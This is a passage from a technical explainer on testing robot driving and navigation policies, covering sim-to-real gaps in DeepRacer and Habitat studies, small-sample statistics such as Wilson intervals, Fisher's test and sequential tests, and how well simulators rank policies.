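All three policies did worse on the real track, but their order stayed the same. With only three policies, the order would stay the same by chance one time in six, so this is weak evidence that simulation ranks policies well. It does show that reversals like those in the other two studies do not always occur.

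### Light and background

Chu, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Sim-To-Real Transfer for Miniature Autonomous Car Racing*, studied changes of light and background in the DeepRacer simulator. They built a test track with the same shape as the training track but different lighting and textures, and used photographs of a real testing site as the background. Each policy drove 50 trials from the same starting point.

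The completion rate was about 40 percentage points lower on the test track than on the training track, even at the most favourable checkpoint. Checkpoints saved after 300, 450 and 600 rounds of training completed 18%, 30% and 18% of their test laps.

Chu and colleagues then used each of these checkpoints as a teacher for a new policy, the student. They gave the teacher an ordinary image and the student an altered copy, and trained the student to choose the same action as the teacher. Trained with six kinds of alteration, the three students completed 39%, 42% and 36% of their test laps. To find out which alterations mattered, they trained more students, leaving out one kind each time.

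The most important alteration pasted pieces of other training images over the upper part of the picture, which taught the students to ignore that area. Without it, the students completed only 25%, 27% and 20%, roughly the same as their teachers. This suggests that the teachers had been steering partly by the background. A policy that does the same would perform poorly on a real track after the barriers were removed.

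Students trained without the changes of colour and brightness completed 43%, 44% and 42%, slightly more than those trained with all six alterations. This is surprising because colour augmentation raised the DeepRacer score from 12 to 26. The five other alterations may have made the colour changes redundant, and a single test track has only one set of lighting and textures. Chu and colleagues suspected that their colour changes produced images too unlike those of the test track, and noted that different alterations might work better on a different track.

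The student with the highest completion rate, 52%, was trained without one type of image noise. It was also 0.23 seconds a lap faster than its teacher. Its true completion rate is probably somewhat lower, since it was the best of 21 students.

Chu and colleagues used teachers because ordinary reinforcement learning with altered images led to slower laps, although it produced even higher completion rates on the test track. The DeepRacer totals could not show such a slowdown, because they count completed trials and the operator sets the throttle.

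Real rooms add problems that neither simulation includes. *Bridging Sim2Real Gap Using Image Gradients* (Nair, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes the entry that won a DeepRacer competition in 2021. Reflections on a marble floor made the policy choose wrong actions. Nair and colleagues cropped out the top 20% of each image, which removed much of the background, and passed the rest through an edge detector, a filter that keeps only the lines where brightness changes sharply. The filter removes most of a soft reflection but keeps painted lines. It would probably also keep hard-edged shadows, so the method may help less in direct sun. The paper gives no success rates with and without the filter, so the size of its effect is unknown.

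Barriers also vary, so two tests "with barriers" can show the camera quite different backgrounds. In the article, the competitor warns that low barriers leave people and objects visible behind them. The mesh screen around the track the competitor built at home let light through, so it needed a lining of black fleece.

Dim light causes a different problem because the camera needs a longer exposure, which blurs the image. According to the article, blur can make the dashed centre line look solid, like the lines at the edges of the track. Blur also increases with speed. During an exposure of a thirtieth of a second, the car moves 1.7 cm at 0.5 m/s and 5.3 cm at 1.6 m/s. A policy could therefore pass tests in dim light at low speed and in good light at high speed, but still fail in dim light at high speed.

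### Floors and grip

None of the five DeepRacer conditions changes only the floor. The closest comparison comes from Cao and colleagues, who ran their policy on their own track and then at the 2022 DeepRacer championship in Las Vegas. Its average lap on their own track took 19.36 seconds, and its fastest lap at the championship took 13.756 seconds. They attribute the improvement mainly to better friction, but note that the light, fences and cars may also have differed.

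Friction would have to roughly double to explain the change in lap time from 19.36 to 13.756 seconds on its own. This estimate assumes that the laps are the same length and that grip limits the car throughout, so its speed grows with the square root of the friction coefficient. The comparison exaggerates the difference because it is between an average lap on one track and the fastest lap on another. The result shows how much a policy's lap time can change between venues, but Cao and colleagues did not measure friction on either floor, so it is unclear how much of the change came from the floor.

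The real-track experiments provide stronger evidence about appearance. Every policy that completed a lap had been trained with random filters that changed the textures in each image but preserved the shapes. A policy trained without these filters completed no runs.

*On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning* (2025) varied friction by different amounts during training and tested each setting over 20 laps. As the variation increased, the cars strayed less from the track but took longer to complete a lap, presumably because the policy had learned to drive slowly enough for the most slippery floor it might meet. Chu and colleagues found the same trade-off with altered images. Siegert and colleagues give the risk of such overcautious policies as one reason to train on the real car instead of in a simulator.

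The DeepRacer simulator sets friction on the car's tyres, not on the ground, according to the competitor's article. Lowering that value simulates a more slippery floor, but only across the whole track. Simulating a single dusty patch or a join between two floor coverings would require further changes to the simulator.

Extra grip can also cause problems by tilting the camera. The real car weighs about 1.5 kg and has a high centre of gravity, so it leans in fast corners, and the camera tilts with it. The simulated car has no suspension and less grip, and it tends to spin out before it leans. Tilted images can therefore be new to a policy when it first runs on a real floor with good grip. Since 2023, AWS's crews have fitted spacers that stiffen the suspension and reduce the lean, so results from a modified car may not apply to an original one, even on the same floor.

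## What six trials per condition can show

In a six-lap test, a car that completes 80% of its laps in the long run will complete all six about 26% of the time, five 39%, four 25%, and three or fewer 10%, so luck has a large effect on any one score. The DeepRacer results from real tracks are 85 such scores, one for each of 17 policies in each of five conditions.

### Success rates that fit a score

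The percentages above come from the binomial model, which assumes that every trial has the same chance of success, *p*, and that the result of one trial does not affect another. The probability of exactly *k* successes in *n* trials is then

$$P(k) = \binom{n}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

Testers know *k* and want to find *p*. The exact interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, contains the success rates that could plausibly have produced the score. For a 95% interval, the lower limit *L* is the rate at which a score of *k* or higher would occur only 2.5% of the time. The upper limit *U* is the rate at which a score of *k* or lower would occur only 2.5% of the time:

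$$\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}L^i(1-L)^{n-i}=0.025, \qquad \sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}U^i(1-U)^{n-i}=0.025$$

For six successes in six trials, the first equation reduces to *L*⁶ = 0.025, so *L* is 0.54. The upper limit is 1, because a policy that never fails would also succeed in all six trials. A perfect score is therefore consistent with any true success rate from 54% to 100%.

The Wilson interval is easier to calculate. With *z* = 1.96 for 95%, its limits are

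$$\frac{k + z^2/2}{n+z^2} \;\pm\; \frac{z}{n+z^2}\sqrt{\frac{k(n-k)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4}}$$

| Successes in six trials | Exact 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0–46% | 0–39% |
| 1 | 0.4–64% | 3–56% |
| 2 | 4–78% | 10–70% |
| 3 | 12–88% | 19–81% |
| 4 | 22–96% | 30–90% |
| 5 | 36–99.6% | 44–97% |
| 6 | 54–100% | 61–100% |

The exact interval contains the true success rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, but it is often wider than necessary. The Wilson interval is narrower and contains the true rate about 95% of the time on average, but less often for some true rates. If a policy's true success rate is 60%, the Wilson interval from six trials misses it about 9% of the time, and the exact interval misses it less than 1% of the time.

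Both intervals are better than the textbook margin of 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, using the observed rate for *p*. After six successes in six trials, that margin is zero, as if the policy could never fail. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, recommend the Wilson or exact interval when the observed rate is close to 0 or 1.

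Someone who cares only about the risk of failure can use a one-sided 95% confidence limit. After *n* trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). That is 39% after six trials, and Gao and colleagues give 13.9% after 20 and 5.8% after 50. Even 50 laps without a crash would therefore not rule out a policy that crashes on one lap in 20.

A Bayesian analysis starts with a distribution of plausible success rates and updates it with the results. *Memory Without Curation* (2026) starts with every rate equally likely, so *s* successes in *n* trials give a Beta(*s* + 1, *n* − *s* + 1) distribution. After six successes in six trials, the central 95% of this distribution runs from 59% to 99.6%, close to the Wilson interval. A tester who had already seen most policies fail in sunlight would have reason to start with lower rates and would get a lower range.

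### Comparing two policies

Suppose policy A completes three of six laps and policy B completes all six. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a result at least this lopsided if the two policies are equally good. In that case, all 220 ways of distributing the nine successes over the 12 trials are equally likely. Of these, 20 give A three and B six, and another 20 give the reverse, so the probability, called the *p*-value, is 40/220, or 0.18.

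In general, if two policies with *n* trials each have *m* successes in total, the probability that *a* of them belong to policy A is

$$P(a) = \frac{\binom{n}{a}\binom{n}{m-a}}{\binom{2n}{m}}$$

The two-sided *p*-value adds up the probabilities of all the splits that are no more likely than the observed one. Against a policy with six successes in six, the results are:

| Other policy's successes | *p*-value |
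|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.015 |
| 0 | 0.002 |

By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant when the *p*-value is below 0.05. With six trials per policy, only a gap of five or six successes meets that standard. A gap of four gives a *p*-value of 0.06 or 0.08, depending on the scores.

Fisher's test is unusually strict with so few trials. Two equally good policies will differ by five or more successes at most 0.6% of the time, and by four or more at most 3.9% of the time. Barnard's test, which does not treat the total number of successes as fixed, would therefore count a gap of four as significant. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) use Barnard's test as their example of a standard test for a fixed number of trials in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* Either test is defensible if the tester chooses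 it before seeing the results.

With six trials per condition, neither test will reliably detect a real difference. If one policy truly completes 90% of its laps and the other 40%, the gap will be five or more in the right direction only 14% of the time, and four or more 38% of the time. These percentages are the two tests' statistical power, and they are so low that a non-significant result is no reason to believe that two policies are equally good.

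Some of the DeepRacer differences are statistically significant even with six trials per condition. In sunlight, the default policy completed no trials and the policy trained with colour augmentation completed all six (*p* = 0.002). Without barriers, the default policy completed one and the colour-augmented policy completed six (*p* = 0.015). In the other three conditions, the counts were five and six, three and five, and three and three, with no clear difference in any of them. Sunlight and the missing barriers account for 11 of the 14 trials by which colour augmentation leads the default policy, so the evidence that it helps is much stronger in those two conditions than elsewhere.

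The table allows 680 comparisons between two policies in the same condition, and in 31 of them the policies differ by five or more successes. If all the policies were equally good, chance would produce about four such gaps at most, so many of the differences must be real. However, 18 of the 31 involve the policy trained at 0.33 m/s, which failed nearly everywhere. At 0.5 m/s and on the tape track, no two policies differ significantly under Fisher's test.

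Testers can also compare conditions for a single policy. The car drove at 0.8–1 m/s in sunlight, so the fairer baseline for the effect of sunlight is the 1 m/s condition. The default policy completed three of six trials at 1 m/s and none in sunlight, but six trials per condition do not separate the effect of the light from chance (*p* = 0.18). The policy completed five trials at 0.5 m/s, which differs more clearly from its result in sunlight (*p* = 0.015), but the higher speed in sunlight could explain some of that difference.

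### Adding up the conditions

Totals out of 30 are more precise. The default policy's total of 12 has a Wilson interval of 25–58%, and the best combination's total of 27 has an interval of 74–97%. Fisher's test gives a *p*-value of about 0.0001 for the difference. *Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption* (2026) reports 30 real trials per task, with an interval of 66–93% for a robot arm that succeeded in 25.

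The top of the DeepRacer ranking is much less certain. A policy trained with dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training, completed 23 trials, compared with 27 for the best combination (*p* = 0.30). A policy would need to complete 19 or fewer to differ significantly from the best combination, so the totals are too close to rank the top six policies, which completed 27, 26, 24, 23, 23 and 22 trials.

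A total out of 30 estimates a policy's average success rate over five equally weighted conditions, not its success rate in any one of them. The policy trained at 2.33 m/s has a higher total than the dropout policy, 24 against 23, but it completed two tape-track trials while the dropout policy completed four.

Pooling also treats successes in different conditions as interchangeable. *Memory Without Curation* explicitly calls outcomes from different tasks exchangeable when it pools them. This does little harm when the set of conditions is fixed, because unequal success rates make the total slightly less variable than the binomial model predicts. The resulting interval is, if anything, too wide.

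The assumption matters much more when a tester wants to predict performance in a new condition. The policy trained at 2.33 m/s completed 80% of its trials, with a Wilson interval of 63–90% for its average over these five conditions. Its scores in the individual conditions were 6, 5, 5, 6 and 2 out of six. If the five conditions were a random sample of places the car might drive, the interval for its average over all such places would be about 46% to 100%. More laps in the same five conditions would hardly narrow that interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from testing only five conditions.

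Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, applies the same reasoning to robot hands. A tester needs about 93 objects to estimate the success rate on unfamiliar objects to within ten percentage points, no matter how many times the hand tries each one.

Adding up the results by condition instead of by policy gives a different view of the same table:

| Condition | Completed trials out of 102 | Share |
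|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 85 | 83% |
| 1 m/s | 62 | 61% |
| Sunlight | 60 | 59% |
| No barriers | 62 | 61% |
| Tape track | 34 | 33% |

The same 17 policies drove in every condition, so differences between policies cannot explain these gaps. Speed had a clear effect. Thirteen policies completed more trials at 0.5 m/s than at 1 m/s, three completed the same number and one completed fewer, a split that would occur by chance about 0.2% of the time. The tape track was clearly harder than the usual track at 1 m/s.

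Sunlight and the missing barriers made almost no difference on average, but the uncertainty is about 13 percentage points either way, so a moderate effect is still possible. Some policies also changed in opposite directions. From the 1 m/s condition to sunlight, the default policy fell from three to zero, while the dropout policy rose from three to five. Either change alone could easily be due to chance.

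### Why some large gaps are luck

A *p*-value of 0.05 is a suitable threshold for one comparison that the tester chose in advance. The 17 totals allow 136 comparisons, and anyone who searches the table for the largest gap has in effect made all of them.

If all 17 policies had the same true success rate, equal to the overall average of 59%, the highest and lowest totals out of 30 would still typically be about ten trials apart, for example 23 and 13. Fisher's test gives that pair a *p*-value of 0.02, even though the policies are equally good. The actual totals range from 4 to 27, more than twice the spread expected by chance, so the training methods led to policies of different quality. A gap of ten between two policies chosen after seeing the results is much weaker evidence of a difference.

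The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. For 136 comparisons, the threshold becomes about 0.0004. The difference between 12 and 27 still meets it, but few of the smaller gaps do. Testers can use a much less strict threshold if they specify the comparisons that matter before they start. If they only want to know whether each of 16 changes improves on the default policy, they have 16 comparisons and a threshold of about 0.003.

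Intervals have the same problem. Abuelsamen points out that a study of 12 methods on seven measures has 84 intervals, and about four of them will not contain the true value even if every calculation is correct. The DeepRacer table is almost the same size, with 85 scores.

### Luck in training

These calculations apply to particular trained policies, but readers take advice about training methods from the table. Two runs of the same method can produce policies of different quality, because the initial parameters and the actions the car tries in training depend on random choices, which are set by a number called the seed. Running more laps with one policy measures that policy better but doesn't show what another seed would have produced.

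To estimate how well a method works on average, a tester can train *S* policies with different seeds and run each one *n* times. If the policies' true success rates have a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of the overall average is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{S} + \frac{w}{Sn}}$$

where *w* is the average of *p*(1 − *p*) over the policies. Suppose a method produces policies that succeed 70% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 15 points between seeds:

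| Policies trained | Trials of each | Total trials | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 23 points |
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 17 points |
| 1 | 600 | 600 | 15 points |
| 5 | 6 | 30 | 10 points |

Six trials of each of five policies give a better estimate than 600 trials of one.

Balaji and colleagues list one checkpoint for each training method in their table of real-track results. They repeated a separate experiment on training speed, but only twice per setting, which can show that results vary but gives a poor estimate of how much. The large lead of colour augmentation over the default policy is therefore good evidence that one trained policy is better than another, but weaker evidence about colour augmentation itself.

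Policies trained separately at 0.33, 1, 1.67 and 2.33 m/s completed 4, 12, 23 and 24 trials, respectively. If training speed had no effect, the results would come out in this increasing order only one time in 24. This is modest evidence that training speed matters, but it allows for chance differences between training runs as well as between trials.

Researchers can also count each run of the whole training process as one trial. This lets them estimate how often a method produces a working policy, which repeated trials of a single policy cannot show. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (Je-Gal, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to write the task definition and simulator code that a robot learns from, and compares how often different ways of doing this produce a successful policy. If seven of ten independent runs of such a process succeeded, the Wilson interval for that method's success rate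 would be 40–89%.

### When trials share a battery, a sunbeam or an operator

The binomial model also assumes that trials are independent, but six laps in quick succession share many of the same conditions. Suppose a car completes 90% of its laps when the sun is high and 30% when it is low, and that each situation is equally common, so it completes 60% on average. The car completes all six laps about 5% of the time if each lap takes place on a separate, randomly chosen occasion, but about 27% of the time if all six take place on one such occasion.

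Statisticians measure this effect with a correlation, ρ, between the results of trials in the same group. For an average success rate, *n* trials in one group are worth about as much as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. In the example ρ is 0.375, so six laps on one occasion are worth about two on separate occasions. All the intervals above would then be too narrow.

Several such influences affect the DeepRacer car. Balaji and colleagues found it hard to hold a constant speed as the battery level changed, so in their checkpoint experiment they accepted laps of between 18 and 22 seconds. The fastest of these laps needs about 50% more sideways grip than the slowest. The drive battery lasts about 45 minutes, so if an operator runs one policy for six 20-second laps in a row, two minutes of driving, all six use nearly the same charge. Over a session, the sun also moves,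 and the operator may place the car more carefully.

This limits even the comparison over 102 trials. If all the sunlight trials took place on one afternoon, they would be weak evidence of how the policies perform on a morning with the sun at a different angle, however many policies were tested.

The problem is extreme in *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulated benchmark for industrial robots. A robot works through a series of jobs without a reset, so the state in which it leaves one job affects the next. The paper recommends treating the whole run as the statistical unit or allowing for the dependence between jobs, but warns that the usual corrections for grouped data can be unreliable when there are few groups.

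Planned differences between trials can have the opposite effect. In the checkpoint experiment, each checkpoint drove three laps in each direction. A policy that always succeeds clockwise and always fails anticlockwise would score three out of six every time. The exact interval of 12–88% would then greatly overstate the uncertainty about its average success rate.

Gao and colleagues recommend running policies in random or alternating order, matching their starting conditions and not telling the operator which policy is running. Alternating keeps a draining battery from giving an advantage to whichever policy went first, but it does not make the trials independent.

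### How many trials a comparison needs

To plan a comparison, a tester chooses the smallest difference worth finding and the power to find it, usually 80%. For true success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, with average *p̄*, the number of independent trials for each policy is approximately

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

| True success rates | Trials per policy |
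|---|---|
| 40% and 90% | 14 |
| 50% and 70% | 93 |
| 80% and 90% | 199 |
| 60% and 70% | 356 |

Fisher's test requires a few more trials than the formula gives, especially in the first row. Gao and colleagues also give the figure of 356 and note that it does not account for dependent trials or multiple comparisons. Halving the difference in success rates roughly quadruples the number of trials needed. If the true success rates of the dropout policy and the best combination were the observed 77% and 90%, a tester would need about 120 trials of each to tell them apart.

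Estimating a single success rate also takes many trials. Abuelsamen calculates that a Wilson interval of ±20 percentage points requires 21 trials in the worst case, when half of them succeed. Narrowing the interval to ±10 points requires 93 trials, and ±5 points requires 381.

Experiments on real robots usually have few trials. Abuelsamen finds that among 39 papers on robot hands that state the number of real trials behind each reported rate, the most common number is ten and the median is 15. Six trials per condition is still low, but testing 17 policies in five conditions is much broader than most tests.

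Matched trials can reduce the number of runs needed. The tester runs both policies from the same starting point under the same conditions, and McNemar's test uses only the pairs in which one policy succeeds and the other fails. Abuelsamen calculates that separating success rates of 50% and 70% takes 57 pairs if the policies disagree in 30% of them, or 114 runs instead of the 186 needed without matching. If they disagree in half the pairs, matching barely reduces the number of runs. With six pairs, the result is significant only if the same policy succeeds and the other fails in all six (*p* = 0.03).

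### Stopping early and giving partial credit

If a tester sees a promising difference after six trials and keeps adding trials until it becomes significant, an ordinary test will produce false alarms more often. For example, checking the results at five evenly spaced points and stopping at the first significant one raises the false alarm rate from 5% to about 14%.

Sequential tests let the tester check the results after every trial without this penalty. STEP, a version that Snyder and colleagues published in 2025, spreads the 5% risk of a false alarm over the largest number of trials the tester is willing to run. With a maximum of 50 trials per policy, that risk may grow by at most 0.1 percentage points after each pair of trials. Before testing begins, a program calculates how likely each combination of scores would be if the policies were equal. It then selects the scores at which testing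 can stop without exceeding that limit.

In simulations and real trials, STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential methods. In one comparison, which resembles a test in a held-out condition, a real two-armed robot cleaned up a spill 80% of the time with a familiar towel and mug, and 28% of the time with unfamiliar ones. STEP reached a decision after 8 to 13 of the 50 trials run in each condition, depending on the maximum number allowed. Sequential tests save effort when the difference is large, but a small difference can still take many trials to detect. In another task, STEP had not reached a decision between success rates of 59% and 68% after 100 trials.

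Graded scores, such as the share of the lap completed, get more information from each run than a simple success or failure. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, describe a sequential test for graded scores called N-SCORE. It keeps a running measure of evidence, *X*, that the new policy is better. *X* starts at 1, and after each pair of trials the program multiplies it by

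$$1 + \xi\,(r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}})$$

where the two scores lie between 0 and 1 and ξ is a weight, also between 0 and 1, that depends only on earlier trials. If the new policy is no better than the old one, this factor averages 1 or less, and the chance that *X* ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. The tester can therefore stop at 20 with a false-alarm rate of no more than 5%. With a constant weight of 0.5, a pair in which only the new policy succeeds multiplies *X* by 1.5, so eight such pairs in a row are enough.

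Snyder and colleagues applied N-SCORE to results from five tasks on real robot arms, with 50 trials per policy on each task and 500 in total. Using only success or failure, STEP would have needed 376 of those trials. With graded scores, N-SCORE needed 286 and an older sequential method needed 260, which are 43% and 48% fewer than the full 500. In simulation, N-SCORE needed 598 of 2,000 trials, or 70% fewer. For apple cutting, 50 trials per policy were too few to separate the policies by success or failure, but 29 were enough with graded scores.

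A graded score can also rank conditions differently from the success rate. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) tested robot-arm policies on 120 simulated tasks. The best policy succeeded in 30% of simple tasks and 13.5% of complex ones, but its average graded score was higher on the complex tasks (0.44 against 0.39). Complex tasks have more steps, which probably gives the robot more chances to earn partial credit. Testers who need the robot to complete laps should therefore report the success rate as well, and set the scoring rules before the first trial.

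Early stopping causes two other problems. As Abuelsamen notes, an ordinary Wilson interval is not valid when the results determine the number of trials, so the tester needs an interval designed for sequential data. Sequential tests also rely on independent trials. If the first ten pairs all run on a fresh battery in the same patch of sun, the test may stop before those conditions change.

### Good uses for six trials

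Six trials are often enough to reject a bad policy, so they work well as a short first screen before a longer test. Suppose an operator needs a policy that completes 90% of its laps and rejects any that completes three or fewer out of six. This rule will reject 82% of policies whose true rate is 40%, and only 1.6% of those whose true rate is 90%. It is far less useful for mediocre policies, because a policy that completes 60% of its laps will pass more than half the time.

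Small tests can also reveal why a policy fails, because an operator can watch every run and the DeepRacer car can log its camera images and decisions. If the car were equally likely to leave the track at any of ten bends, the chance of it leaving at the same bend in all six trials would be one in 100,000. A success rate of zero out of six would not show where the car left the track.

The operator can then test the suspected cause. If the car fails wherever a patch of sunlight crosses the lane, the operator can run the same policy repeatedly from the same starting point, blocking the light on every other run. Six failures with the patch and six successes without it give a *p*-value of 0.002, so 12 short runs would be enough to identify the problem for that policy at that bend.

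## Habitat and LoCoBot: whether simulated tests rank policies as reality does

A tester who cannot run hundreds of real trials can use a simulator instead, provided it ranks the policies as real trials would. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020) tested one simulator's rankings by running nine policies over the same routes in a real room and in a simulated copy of it.

The simulator was Habitat, which produces camera images from 3D scans of real buildings. The robot was LoCoBot, which has wheels and is about 60 cm tall. Its task, called PointNav, was to reach a point at a given distance and direction, without a map and in a room not used in its training.

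### One room, three layouts and 405 real runs

The room measured 6.5 by 10 metres. Kadian and colleagues arranged tall cardboard boxes in an easy, a medium and a hard layout, and scanned each one with a 3D camera. Each layout had five routes that formed a loop, and the robot drove every route three times with each of nine policies, making 405 real runs. These took about six minutes each, or 40.5 hours in total, while the simulated tests took less than a minute.

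At each step, a policy could move the robot forward 25 cm, turn it 30 degrees left or right, or stop. A run succeeded if the robot stopped within 20 cm of the goal, and failed after 200 steps or more than 40 collisions.

All nine policies were trained by reinforcement learning in scans of 72 other buildings. Each used one of three inputs: a depth camera, a colour camera, or a colour camera with a program that estimates depth from the image. For each input, one policy trained with random errors in the robot's movements, one with errors half as large, and one with no errors but with "sliding", a simulator setting that mattered a great deal.

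### Ranking policies and predicting their success rates

Kadian and colleagues measured the agreement between simulator and reality with the sim-versus-real correlation coefficient, or SRCC. It is the ordinary Pearson correlation, with one point for each policy. If policy *i* scores *sᵢ* in simulation and *rᵢ* on the real robot, and the averages are *s̄* and *r̄*, then

$$\text{SRCC} = \frac{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)(r_i-\bar r)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)^2}}$$

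A value near 1 means that real scores rise with simulated scores in nearly a straight line, but the two sets of scores can still differ widely. Suppose three policies succeed 80%, 85% and 90% of the time in simulation but 30%, 50% and 70% in reality. The coefficient is 1, although the simulator overestimates the first policy by 50 points. If another simulator gives rates of 52%, 50% and 48% and the real rates are 48%, 50% and 52%, every prediction is within four points but the coefficient is −1. The first simulator is better for choosing a policy, even though the second predicts more accurately how often the robot will fail.

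### Results under the 2019 settings

Kadian and colleagues first used the simulator settings of the 2019 Habitat Challenge, a public competition held entirely in simulation. With these settings, the coefficient was 0.603 for SPL and only 0.18 for success rate. All but one of the policies succeeded nearly every time in simulation, while their real success rates varied widely, so simulated success rate could not be used to rank them. DeepRacer's simulated progress scores had the same weakness.

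The SPL scores for each policy, from best to worst on the real robot, were:

| Input | Training | Real robot | Simulator, 2019 settings | Simulator, sliding off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth camera | Full movement errors | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Estimated depth | Full movement errors | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Depth camera | Sliding, no errors | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Colour camera | Sliding, no errors | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
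| Depth camera | Half movement errors | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Estimated depth | Sliding, no errors | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Estimated depth | Half movement errors | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Colour camera | Full movement errors | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| Colour camera | Half movement errors | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

Under the 2019 settings, the simulator put nine of the 36 pairs formed by the nine policies in the wrong order. Random guessing would get about 18 wrong. The simulator ranked the best policy first, but by only 0.01.

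### How sliding along walls distorts the score

When a simulated robot hits a wall under the 2019 settings, it slides along the wall instead of stopping. Many simulators and video games work this way because it makes human control smoother. A policy can exploit it as follows:

1. The robot is touching an obstacle at an angle, and the policy commands a forward move of 25 cm.
2. The obstacle blocks the move, so the simulator slides the robot along its surface.
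3. The robot ends the step closer to the goal, sometimes on the far side of a corner.
4. The simulator records the distance travelled as a straight line between the start and end of the step, even if that line passes through the obstacle. For SPL, the collision therefore counts as a short cut.
5. Training reinforces the actions that led to the high score, so the policy learns to steer into obstacles.

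A bump sensor stops the real LoCoBot on contact. In simulation, if the robot meets a flat wall at 45 degrees and sliding preserves the part of its movement parallel to the wall, each command moves it about 18 cm. After ten commands, the simulated robot has moved about 1.8 m along the wall, while the real one is still where it made contact.

Sliding also helps policies that never trained with it, because accidental collisions hinder them less. Turning it off lowered SPL in the simulated room by an average of 0.20 for the three policies trained with sliding and 0.13 for the other six.

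In this room, the three policies trained with sliding had an average real SPL of 0.61, compared with 0.55 for the others, although Kadian and colleagues write that policies that exploit sliding fail disastrously on a real robot. Those three policies also trained without movement errors, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of sliding. Still, it suggests that sliding harmed the simulated test's ability to predict real performance more than it harmed the policies.

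A simulator's collision rules can also be too strict. In *GASE* (2026), a navigation policy succeeded less often in simulation than on the real robot because the simulator penalised contact more heavily.

### What tuning the simulator achieved

Kadian and colleagues then searched for the settings that gave the highest correlation coefficient. They tried 22 combinations, with sliding on or off and 11 levels of random movement error. The best combination had sliding off and no movement error. It raised the correlation for success from 0.18 to 0.844 and for SPL from 0.603 to 0.875, and reduced the number of pairs in the wrong order from nine to five.

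The 2019 settings had no movement error either, so turning off sliding accounts for the whole improvement. Real robots make movement errors, but Kadian and colleagues suspect that their model of those errors was inaccurate.

After tuning, no misranked pair of policies differed by more than 0.09 in real SPL, whereas one pair misranked under the 2019 settings differed by 0.20. With only 45 real runs per policy, a difference of 0.09 could arise by chance, so some of the remaining misrankings may come from chance variation in the real scores.

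Counting reversals gives trivial and serious ranking mistakes the same weight. Two studies of robot arms, *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) and *RoboSnap* (2026), therefore report the mean maximum rank violation alongside the correlation. For each policy, this measure takes the largest difference in real-world performance between that policy and any other that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these differences over all policies. For the SPL scores above, the mean maximum rank violation falls from about 0.11 to 0.04.

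Tuning the simulator also brought its scores closer to the real ones, reducing the average gap in SPL from 0.14 to 0.05. Simulated scores were still too low for the three policies that used estimated depth, by 0.13 on average, but were within 0.04 of the real score for each of the others. Perhaps the depth program works better on real photographs than on images generated from a scan.

### How far to trust the tuned coefficient

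Kadian and colleagues chose the settings using the same nine policies and room on which they report the result, so selection bias will tend to make the best of the 22 coefficients too high. The chosen setting is independently justified, because the real robot stops when it hits something. This makes the result easier to believe than if the search had settled on an arbitrary level of movement error, but a proper check would still need new policies or a new room.

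Nine points also leave a lot of uncertainty. An approximate 95% confidence interval for a correlation *r* from *n* independent points is

$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{artanh}(r) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right)$$

For success rate, this gives a range of about 0.41 to 0.97 around the tuned value of 0.844, and about −0.55 to 0.75 around the original 0.18. The overlap between these ranges does not show that the improvement was luck, because both coefficients use the same policies and the same real runs.

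The tuned SPL correlation stays between 0.83 and 0.91 when any one policy is left out, so it does not depend on a single policy. The original SPL correlation is much less stable. Leaving out the policy that scored 0.37 in simulation and 0.53 in reality raises it from about 0.61 to 0.79, and raises the tuned correlation to 0.91. That one policy therefore accounts for more than half of the improvement in the SPL correlation.

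The choice of simulated building may matter more. Kadian and colleagues also tested the nine policies in simulated homes, offices and other buildings from the Gibson collection of scans. The SPL scores from those buildings had a correlation of 0.74 with the real laboratory scores when sliding was on, but only 0.24 when it was off. Nine policies are too few to establish that turning off sliding made those tests less useful, and the cluttered Gibson buildings may require different skills from a room of cardboard boxes. But the high coefficient applies to a simulated copy of the room where the robot will drive, so it is not evidence that the same simulator ranks policies correctly when they are tested in simulations of other places.

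The coefficient also depends on the quality of the scan. It fell by 23% when Kadian and colleagues deleted 5% of the triangles that make up the scanned surfaces.

The study also did not systematically vary conditions such as lighting, floor surface or speed. The obstacles differed between layouts, and each simulated layout matched its real counterpart. A simulator can rank policies well in a faithful copy of a room but still misrank them when someone opens the blinds, because it may render glare badly or omit it.

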